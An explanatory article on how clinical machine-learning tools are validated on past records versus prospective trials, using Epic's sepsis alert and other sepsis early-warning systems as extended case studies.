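# Clinical machine-learning tools: what tests on past records can show, and what only prospective trials can

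## What a held-out test measures and what a trial measures

A clinical machine-learning tool is software that takes data about a patient (such as age, blood results, a scan or consultation notes) and returns an estimate or recommendation meant to guide care. Some tools estimate the chance that a disease is already present, some estimate the chance of a later event, such as death within 30 days, and some propose a treatment. Developers build these tools by fitting a statistical model to the records of past patients, and mostly judge them on past records too. But a hospital considering buying a tool wants to know whether its patients will fare better once its clinicians have it.

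Researchers have pointed out since at least the 1990s that using a model to guide decisions is an intervention and calls for evidence about cause and effect (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*). Meanwhile, they have built models faster than they have evaluated them. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, cite more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for prognosis in covid-19, and add that very few prediction models are in routine clinical use.

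### How developers train and test a model

Training uses a table with a row for each patient, a column for each measurement, and a column for the outcome to be predicted. It adjusts the model's internal numbers until the predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A flexible model can also fit chance patterns in those particular patients' data, which statisticians call overfitting. Collins and colleagues show how large this effect can be, using data on 20,207 trauma patients from the CRASH-2 clinical trial. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and fitted a model to each that predicted death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. A model fitted to all the data scored 0.815 on the AUC, a scale (defined below) on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In small samples, models tested on the same patients used to fit them scored from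 0.7 to just under 1.

Developers keep some records, called the held-out test set, out of training and test the model on them. This is retrospective validation, because the data already exist and the test doesn't affect anyone's care. What a good score means depends on how the developers divided the records.

The simplest way to hold out a test set is to assign rows to the training or test set at random. But if a patient has several rows, such as one per visit or one per slice of a scan, the same person can end up in both sets, and the model can score well by recognising people instead of disease. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) reports that Yağış and colleagues found that dividing brain MRI slices at random inflated test accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four datasets. Eye photographs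 can have a similar problem when a patient's left eye is in the training set and the right eye is in the test set.

Splitting by patient, so that all of one person's rows stay on one side, removes that overlap. The score then measures performance on new patients from the same hospital and period. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives the general rule that test records should relate to the training records in the same way as the patients on whom the tool will be used. By that rule, splitting by row is sometimes right. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that it may suit a tool that makes personalised predictions for people it has already measured. However, M. A. Little argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that splitting by patient leaves an important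 problem unfixed.

Even a clean random split by patient is weaker evidence than it looks. Both parts come from the same source, so Collins and colleagues consider it a misnomer to call them independent. Splitting also tempts researchers to try new splits until they get a score they like. Collins and colleagues prefer to fit the model to all the data and estimate the overfitting by bootstrapping. This means refitting the model on many random resamples, averaging how much better each refitted model scores on its own resample than on the original data, and subtracting that average from the original model's score. Checking the test set repeatedly does similar damage without any re-splitting, because each look can influence the next choice of model or threshold. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) could confirm an untouched test set in only 46.5% of the 43 cases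 it assessed on that point.

In a split by date, the developer trains the model on earlier patients and tests it on later ones. This guards against a leak that *bioLeak* (2026) describes, in which a random split lets the model train on information that did not yet exist when the prediction was due. The score shows whether a model built on last year's patients still works on this year's in the same place. It is little evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere, and if care changed between the two periods, the developer has trained the model on outdated practice.

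Finally, a developer can test a model on patients from a hospital or system that supplied no training data, which is called external validation. A thorough version leaves out each site in turn. According to Collins and colleagues, the developers of the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in adults with covid-19, did this with 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK and got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.77 in each. This is good evidence that the model ranks patients about equally well across the UK. A test at a single outside hospital gives much weaker evidence. In *Beyond One-Time Validation*, Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) note that a model's performance can change after it has passed validation, because equipment, procedures and patients differ between institutions, and staffing and disease change within an institution over time.

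### Reading the score

Ten invented patients are enough to define the usual measures. The tool estimates each patient's risk, and clinicians act when the estimate is 40% or more.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Flagged | Had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | yes |
| B | 80% | yes | yes |
| C | 60% | yes | no |
| D | 50% | yes | yes |
| E | 40% | yes | no |
| F | 30% | no | no |
| G | 20% | no | yes |
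| H | 10% | no | no |
| I | 10% | no | no |
| J | 10% | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here four of six, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here three of five, or 60%.

The AUC does not depend on the threshold. If every patient who had the outcome is paired with every patient who did not, the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the patient who had the outcome has the higher score. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. D scores lower than C, and G scores lower than C, E and F. The other 20 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83.

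Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. The five highest predictions average 64%, and 60% of those patients had the outcome. The five lowest average 16%, and 20% of those patients had it. Both matches are close for so few patients. Dividing every prediction by ten would keep the patients in the same order, so the AUC would still be 0.83, but patient A's predicted risk would drop to 9% and the tool would flag nobody.

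This split between ranking and calibration occurs in real models. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. In 894 women outside its training data, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91, but the number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

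A weakness of positive predictive value is that it changes with how common the condition is. Take a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 400 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 320 correctly and 60 wrongly, a predictive value of 84%. If only 40 are ill, it flags 32 correctly and 96 wrongly, and the predictive value is 25%. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) describe a case where this matters in *AI as an intervention*. Models can look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test, but their findings can be checked only for patients whose clinicians also ordered an echocardiogram. The people such a model could help most are those who never had an echocardiogram, and the disease will occur at a different rate among them.

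### Net benefit, and the treatment effect inside it

None of these measures weighs a missed case against a false alarm, and Van Calster and colleagues are blunt that no AUC is high enough to label a model useful. Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, puts the weighing in:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1−p)

TP is the number of true positives (flagged patients who have the condition), FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients, and p the risk threshold above which clinicians would act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains the factor p/(1−p). If treating a patient with the disease brings a gain G, and treating a patient without it brings a loss L, treatment is worthwhile when risk × G exceeds (1 − risk) × L. The two sides are equal at the threshold, so p/(1−p) = L/G. Choosing a threshold therefore also sets the relative weight of the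 two kinds of error. A threshold of 10%, for example, means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each needed one.

For ADNEX the decision is between advanced and conservative surgery, and 10% is a common risk threshold. The model flagged 578 of the 894 women, 414 correctly and 164 wrongly, so its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.44. Giving all the women advanced surgery scores 434/894 − (460/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.43, and giving it to none scores zero. The model's advantage over giving everyone advanced surgery is smaller than its AUC of 0.91 might suggest. It is equivalent to about 1.4 extra true positives per 100 women, or about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 with no additional cancers missed.

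The net benefit formula has no term for the treatment effect, because the choice of threshold already assumes one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally bad side-effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, a patient needs a 10% risk before the gain matches the harm. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, 5% is enough. If it does nothing, no level of risk justifies taking it, yet anyone still using the 10% threshold would calculate a clearly positive net benefit. The formula also assumes that the gain G is the same for every patient with the condition and that clinicians treat everyone the model flags.

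Predictions about the future are also hard to score, because a true positive can depend on an outcome that no one can observe. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) defines a true positive, in the case of statins, as a person who took the drug and would have had a cardiovascular event without it.

### One record, one decision

The records of a patient who had surgery show the result of surgery, but not the result the same patient would have had under radiotherapy, which is called a counterfactual outcome. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (2022) notes that one can observe the result of treatment A or of treatment B, but never both. Splitting the data more carefully does not help, because counterfactual outcomes are missing from both the training data and the test data. A held-out test therefore measures how well a model predicts outcomes when physicians treat patients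 as they did before, but a useful tool will change how they treat patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give an example of how an accurate model can lead to harmful decisions. A centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, and decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. It trains a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. The model predicts well because fast-growing tumours kill sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre would withhold treatment from the patients more likely to benefit.

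Suppose, for illustration, that 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Under the old policy everyone gets radiotherapy, and 40 of the fast group and 70 of the slow group survive six months. Growth rate alone then has an AUC of 0.65. Under the new policy the fast group goes untreated and only 20 of them survive. Use of the tool has caused 20 more deaths, but its AUC has risen to 0.75 because the patients it marked as likely to die now die more often. A centre that monitored only the AUC would record a success. Conversely, a model that steers effective prevention towards high-risk patients can lower its own AUC, because the events it predicted no longer occur.

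Calibration would at least have shown a change, since the model predicted 40% survival in the fast group and actual survival was 20%. But stable calibration does not show that a model helps patients. For a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, the paper proves that a model well calibrated both before and after its introduction either did not change treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

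It helps, then, to keep apart three claims that often travel together under the word "validated".

A claim that a model predicts well is about how its scores relate to outcomes under existing care. Held-out tests can support this claim, but external validation and silent trials support it better. In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients while clinicians cannot see its output.

To show that a model would choose better than the physician, a test must compare their choices for the same patient. Past records may be enough when the choice is a diagnosis, because a biopsy or later follow-up shows who was right. They usually aren't enough when the choice is a treatment, because they show the outcome of only the treatment the patient received. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) describes a way around this when an earlier trial assigned the treatments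 at random. Researchers average the outcomes of patients whose assigned treatment matched the tool's advice, then compare that with the average for patients whose assigned treatment matched current practice. Ordinary records allow a similar estimate, called off-policy evaluation, but only if they contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They seldom do, because physicians choose treatments partly by how ill or frail a patient looks (confounding by indication).

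The claim that patients do better when physicians have the tool is about a whole system of care, including both software and people. Testing it requires a prospective comparison, a study planned in advance that follows patients treated with and without the tool. Randomised comparisons are the most convincing.

### From accuracy to benefit

How far apart these claims can drift is easiest to see with numbers. Take 1,000 patients, each facing a decision with a right answer. The tool is right on 900 and physicians on 800, and the tool is right wherever the physicians are. That leaves 100 patients for whom its advice would correct a mistake. Physicians accept half of those corrections, so 50 patients get a different decision. Each accepted correction lowers the patient's risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points, and 50 × 0.20 = 10. In one line:

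1,000 patients × 0.10 correctable × 0.50 accepted × 0.20 lower risk = 10 bad outcomes averted

A tool that is right 90% of the time can help one patient in a hundred, which may be well worth having. But that share is the product of several factors. If any of them is zero, the tool helps no one, yet its AUC on the test set stays the same because the AUC depends only on the model's scores and the outcomes in the records.

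If physicians are already right about the same 900 patients as the tool, it cannot improve their decisions. The assumption that the tool is right about every patient physicians get right also favors the tool. With the same totals, it could be right about 200 patients whom physicians get wrong and wrong about 100 whom they get right. If physicians accepted 40% of the good advice and, because it happened to sound more plausible, 80% of the bad, 80 decisions would get better and 80 would get worse. If each error did as much harm as each correction did good, there would be no net benefit.

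The second factor is uptake, the share of cases in which clinicians see the output and act on it. Uptake is zero if the advice appears on a screen that nobody opens or arrives after the clinician has placed the order.

The last factor is what the changed decision does for the patient. It is zero if the new treatment works no better than the one it replaces, or if the patient never receives it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally separates whether the recommendation entered the decision, what the clinician then intended, which treatment the patient got, and what followed. It also shows that average uptake can mislead. A tool might recommend treatment for everyone in two equally large groups, when treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and has no effect in the other. If clinicians follow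 the advice for 90% of the responsive group and 50% of the other, treatment averts 90 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. If those percentages are swapped, it averts 50, although average uptake is 70% in both cases.

A tool can be worse than physicians overall and still help them. Suppose it is right on only 700 of the 1,000 patients, including 100 whom physicians get wrong. If physicians take its advice on half of those 100 and reject all its bad advice, they again avert 10 outcomes. So a tool that fails to beat physicians on past records might still pass a trial, though that would depend on physicians being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

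### What randomisation adds

A randomised trial measures the product of these factors directly. Measuring each factor separately and multiplying them is harder in practice, because the measurements would come from different places and rest on different assumptions. Uptake in particular is hard to know before anyone has used the tool.

A randomized trial estimates a tool's effect without revealing what would have happened to any individual patient under the alternative. If clinicians choose whether to use a new tool, those who volunteer may be more careful or see healthier patients, and either could explain a difference in outcomes. Comparing the year before the tool's introduction with the year after has a similar flaw, because other policies change too. When access is assigned at random, carefulness, case mix and unrecorded factors can't influence who gets it, so the two groups are alike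 on average except for the tool. The group without access then shows what would have happened, on average, to the group with it. The difference in outcomes estimates the effect of having the tool, including cases where clinicians ignore its advice or patients don't receive the treatment. Chance imbalances remain, but they shrink as the trial grows.

For tools that advise clinicians, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomisation, which randomly assigns clinicians, wards or clinics instead of individual patients. Whatever the unit, the analysis has to count everyone in their assigned group. Dropping the clinicians who never opened the tool would leave only those who chose to use it, who may differ from the comparison group in other ways.

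A cluster trial cannot replace a held-out test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that clinicians in both groups still choose each patient's treatment, so the trial cannot directly check a model's prediction of what a given treatment would do for a given patient. A null result also does not show which factor was zero. To find out, investigators need a log of the intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues ask for a record of whether clinicians used the output, what they intended, which treatment the patient received, and why any of these departed from the recommendation.

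## Sepsis alerts: predicting what clinicians already suspect

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Roughly one in three people who die in US hospitals has it. Antibiotics and fluids help more the sooner they start, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% rise in mortality with each hour of delay. But the early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, also occur in many other illnesses. An alert could save lives if it fired a few hours before anyone suspected sepsis, but even an accurate alert would probably save none if it fired after the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

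Epic Systems supplies a sepsis alert with the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. Dutta and colleagues call this alert perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic built this version from 405,000 patient encounters at three healthcare organisations and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

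### The Michigan validation

Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had supplied none of the training data, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUC was 0.63. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%).

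| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The positive predictive value was 12% (843/6,971), so clinicians would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Among patients with no alert, 5% had sepsis. An alert therefore indicated a slightly higher risk of sepsis, but the risk was still low.

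According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration". Epic said this threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The objection isn't strong, because Michigan's hospital did use a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold also delays the alert. EHRIntelligence describes a study in which thresholds of 8 to 10 gave better overall accuracy, but clinicians had already acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score got that high.

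Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The Michigan researchers considered this a poor yield, at 7% of all sepsis cases, but Epic also argued that clinicians might otherwise have missed these 183 patients. Past records can't settle which matters more, because they don't show whether a clinician would have acted on the alert. There were 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients, and clinicians who see that many alerts tend to stop reading them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

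Michigan's result was fairly typical. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a meta-analysis that put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65 across outside validations. But results varied a lot between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

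Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures exists because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, explains the difference in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used criteria based on signs of infection and organ dysfunction, which are closer to those of the federal agencies that monitor sepsis. Singh's complaint was that Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, although clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

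No single test establishes who has sepsis, so researchers must choose a definition, and their choice can change the results considerably. Dutta and colleagues evaluated Epic's newer model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three standard definitions. Sepsis-3, which is common in research, gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85, and a definition based on Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94.

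### How clinicians' orders enter the score

The date of onset matters more than the number of cases because it determines which of the model's scores the test includes. A hypothetical patient shows how a late alert can look early.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The patient arrives with a fever and a fast pulse | 3 |
| 15:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics | 3 |
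| 15:15 | The model recalculates, with the new orders now in the record | 8 |
| 17:00 | Test results show organ dysfunction, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis | 9 |

The usual test takes the highest score before the patient meets the definition of sepsis. Here that score is 8, above the threshold of 6, so the test counts a correct alert with one hour and 45 minutes of warning. But the doctor had ordered antibiotics 15 minutes before the alert, and that order raised the score because the first Epic model used antibiotics as an input.

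*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this order of events occurs and how much it helps the model. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

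| Scores included | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before that point and before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Its predictive value of 5% is almost exactly the share of all patients who had sepsis, so a patient who triggered an alert at that stage was about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

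Copying may explain only part of the drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Early in a stay, the record holds less data of every kind, including vital signs and test results, and any model would do worse with less data. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so scarce data may account for more of the fall than the loss of clinicians' orders does. The distinction hardly matters to a hospital, since neither model was useful before treatment began.

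The definition of sepsis makes the problem worse because it dates onset late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that warned five hours before the patient met that definition could therefore still alert clinicians two hours after they would have started antibiotics.

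This differs from ordinary data leakage, in which a model is trained or tested on information that did not yet exist at the time of prediction. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that the doctor's order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. Every timestamp is correct, so a check for leakage finds nothing. External validation can also miss the problem, because doctors at other hospitals order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis too. Orders are also highly informative. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

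A model that relies on orders can still be useful after clinicians have recognised the illness, for instance to judge which patients with suspected sepsis are likely to deteriorate. But if a hospital buys it to catch cases that staff would overlook, the model will lack its best inputs in those cases, because nobody has ordered anything. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends stating when in the patient's care the tool is meant to work and testing it with only the information that exists by then. This does not fully exclude the effects of clinicians' suspicion, because a worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure more often before anyone orders a test, and the extra readings can reach the model.

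### The redesigned model

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, released it in August 2022 and switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. The new version combines many small decision trees, and each health system adapts it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

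In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, from the period right after each system switched it on. About 3% of the encounters involved sepsis. To compare sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
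|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians' first order, correct alerts | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

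The old model, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. The more important result is in the second row. Discarding every score after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the new model's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the objection that seriously undermined the first version is much weaker against the second.

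Most alerts are still false alarms, even at the best site, where about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so one hospital can't simply use another's threshold. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis definition in the first hour without a blood count (last row of the table), because Epic advises users to ignore scores from that hour if the count isn't available yet. Those patients probably included some of the quickest and most urgent cases.

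A high AUC can also come from easy comparisons. At the nine hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Ranking them below very ill ward patients raises a model's AUC, but clinicians don't need help telling these groups apart. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Easy comparisons may partly explain why the new model looked better at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all stays lasted about five hours or less. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis was also easier to detect at those sites because more of it began outside the hospital.

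In Dutta and colleagues' silent trial, discarding scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics left the Sepsis-3 result unchanged. Discarding those after the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75. The lactate cutoff is informative because lactate was the most common first order in Kamran and colleagues' data. But the average predictive value across thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the cutoff probably also changed the mix of patients in the comparison. The evidence that the new version gives warning before clinicians act is good, but less clear than it would appear from the first three numbers in the table's second row alone.

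### Alerts that change the outcomes they are scored on

Clinicians in the four-system study, unlike those in the silent trial, could see the alerts and respond to them. This is a problem because their responses can raise or lower measured accuracy.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody sees the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 develop sepsis. The predictive value is 40%, the sensitivity is 40/60, or 67%, and the AUC of the flag is 0.80. The hospital then turns the alerts on, and clinicians treat all the flagged patients early, which prevents sepsis in 20 of the 40. The predictive value drops to 20%, the sensitivity to 20/40, or 50%, and the AUC to 0.71. The model has not changed and fewer patients develop sepsis, but a hospital that watched only these measures might conclude that the alert had stopped working. Retraining the model could then do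 harm, because patients of this kind develop sepsis less often in the new records, and a model fitted to those records might no longer flag the people whom the alert was protecting.

Sepsis-3 also allows the opposite error. Under this definition, a patient has a suspected infection if clinicians take a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics within a set period, and has sepsis if organ function also worsens around the same time. Suppose 20 of the flagged patients have failing organs for another reason, such as heart disease, and the alert prompts doctors to take cultures and start antibiotics as a precaution. All 20 would then meet the definition although none has an infection, and the alert would appear to have been right.

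If both things happen together, the flagged group again contains 40 recorded cases and the total is again 60. Every accuracy measure returns to its original value, even though the alert has prevented 20 cases and led to 20 needless courses of antibiotics. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model's arrival, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Their other point is stronger, because each hospital was already using the first version's alerts, and replacing an alert should disturb clinicians' habits less than introducing one.

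Low scores can also appear correct because doctors acted on them. If a doctor doesn't order a culture or antibiotics because the score is low, a patient with real sepsis never meets the definition, and the missed case appears in the records as a correct prediction.

A prediction can also help cause the predicted outcome, as in van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example. If a hospital denied intensive-care beds to the septic shock patients with the highest predicted mortality, more of those patients would die.

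### Whether patients do better

Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths or other patient outcomes, and Dutta and colleagues call for further work on the new version's clinical effect. A before-and-after study of the first version found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis once the alert was in use. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result. The study identified sepsis patients through billing codes, and a hospital paying more attention to sepsis will diagnose more mild cases. Those patients mostly survive, so the death rate among diagnosed patients falls even if the alert saves no one.

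A larger study evaluated TREWS, a machine-learning alert from Johns Hopkins. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for the patients' condition (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

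Restricting the analysis to patients who had not yet received antibiotics deals well with the timing problem. But all 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones and doesn't show what would have happened without TREWS. Patients who got quick responses may also have received better care in general. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients whose alerts were answered later may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, and that the researchers describe the result as an association. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* overstates the evidence by presenting the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

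*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a comparison with and without the tool. It covers COMPOSER, a neural-network alert at two emergency departments in San Diego, and compares 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alert's introduction with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The alert went to nurses, who said they would notify a doctor immediately in more than half of cases. After the introduction, in-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 9.5%, against an expected 11.4% without the alert. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 fewer deaths.

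The expected death rate of 11.4% is a statistical model's projection of mortality without the alert, based on past trends, the season and the patients' characteristics. Mortality before the alert was 10.3%, so the projected rise accounts for more than half of the estimated benefit. The study found a significant fall at only one of the two hospitals, and it had no hospital without the alert to compare over the same months.

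The number of diagnosed patients may have shifted too. The published counts give 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the alert and 7.9 a day after it. At the old rate, the later period would have had about 1,042 patients instead of 1,152. If the additional 110 all had mild illness and survived, the roughly 109 deaths among the rest would give a mortality of 10.5%, about the same as before COMPOSER. A small increase in diagnosis could therefore produce the raw fall from 10.3% to 9.5%. This is only a possibility, since the later period ran from December to April, when respiratory infections are common and could explain the extra patients, and the average severity at onset barely changed.

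Randomisation can remove most of these doubts, but randomised trials of machine-learning alerts have mostly been small or have measured treatment speed. Boussina and colleagues mention a trial in 142 patients that found lower mortality and shorter stays. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies assessed more than diagnostic accuracy. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Time to antibiotics is a process measure, and earlier antibiotics do not necessarily reduce deaths.

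One randomised study tested Epic's first model. MetroHealth, the Cleveland health system that later took part in the four-system validation, reported that emergency patients whose clinicians had the alert got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients under usual care. The study was small and at one centre, and other researchers have seen no improvement in the time to antibiotics with the same model. Still, the result is a reason not to reject a tool on its AUC alone. The MetroHealth alert went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses, and a mediocre prediction may do some good if it gets patients treated sooner.

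The largest randomised test of a sepsis alert, the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, used no machine learning. Its alert applied a simple bedside rule called qSOFA, which checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the trial's protocol, describes how the software computed the alert in all 45 wards from the start but kept it hidden at first. Every two months, five more wards began to show it to nurses and doctors, in a random order, until all of them did. The main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days among all patients on the wards, whether or not they were diagnosed with sepsis, so extra diagnoses of mild sepsis could not distort it.

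The results, published in *JAMA* in 2024, covered about 60,000 patients. Mortality was 15% lower in relative terms with the alert (confidence interval 7% to 23%), and patients who triggered it were more likely to have their lactate measured and to receive fluids. In this design, each ward hides the alert at first and shows it later, so the analysis has to separate the alert's effect from changes over time. That was harder than usual because the trial began in October 2019 and continued into the covid-19 pandemic.

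SCREEN is good evidence that telling ward staff about possible sepsis can save lives. It does not directly support the claim that a better predictor would save more, because it compared a simple alert with no alert. A hospital that already uses a simple alert would need a trial comparing it with the machine-learning alert, counting deaths among all patients.

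## Choosing an antibiotic: when records reveal the result of every option

Sepsis alerts are hard to evaluate on past records, partly because clinicians' orders help determine who counts as having sepsis. Antibiotic choices for urinary tract infections are easier to evaluate because a laboratory can grow the bacteria from a patient's urine and test them against many drugs, including drugs the patient never took. The record then shows which of those drugs would have covered the infection, so researchers can compare an algorithm's choice with the physician's for the same patient.

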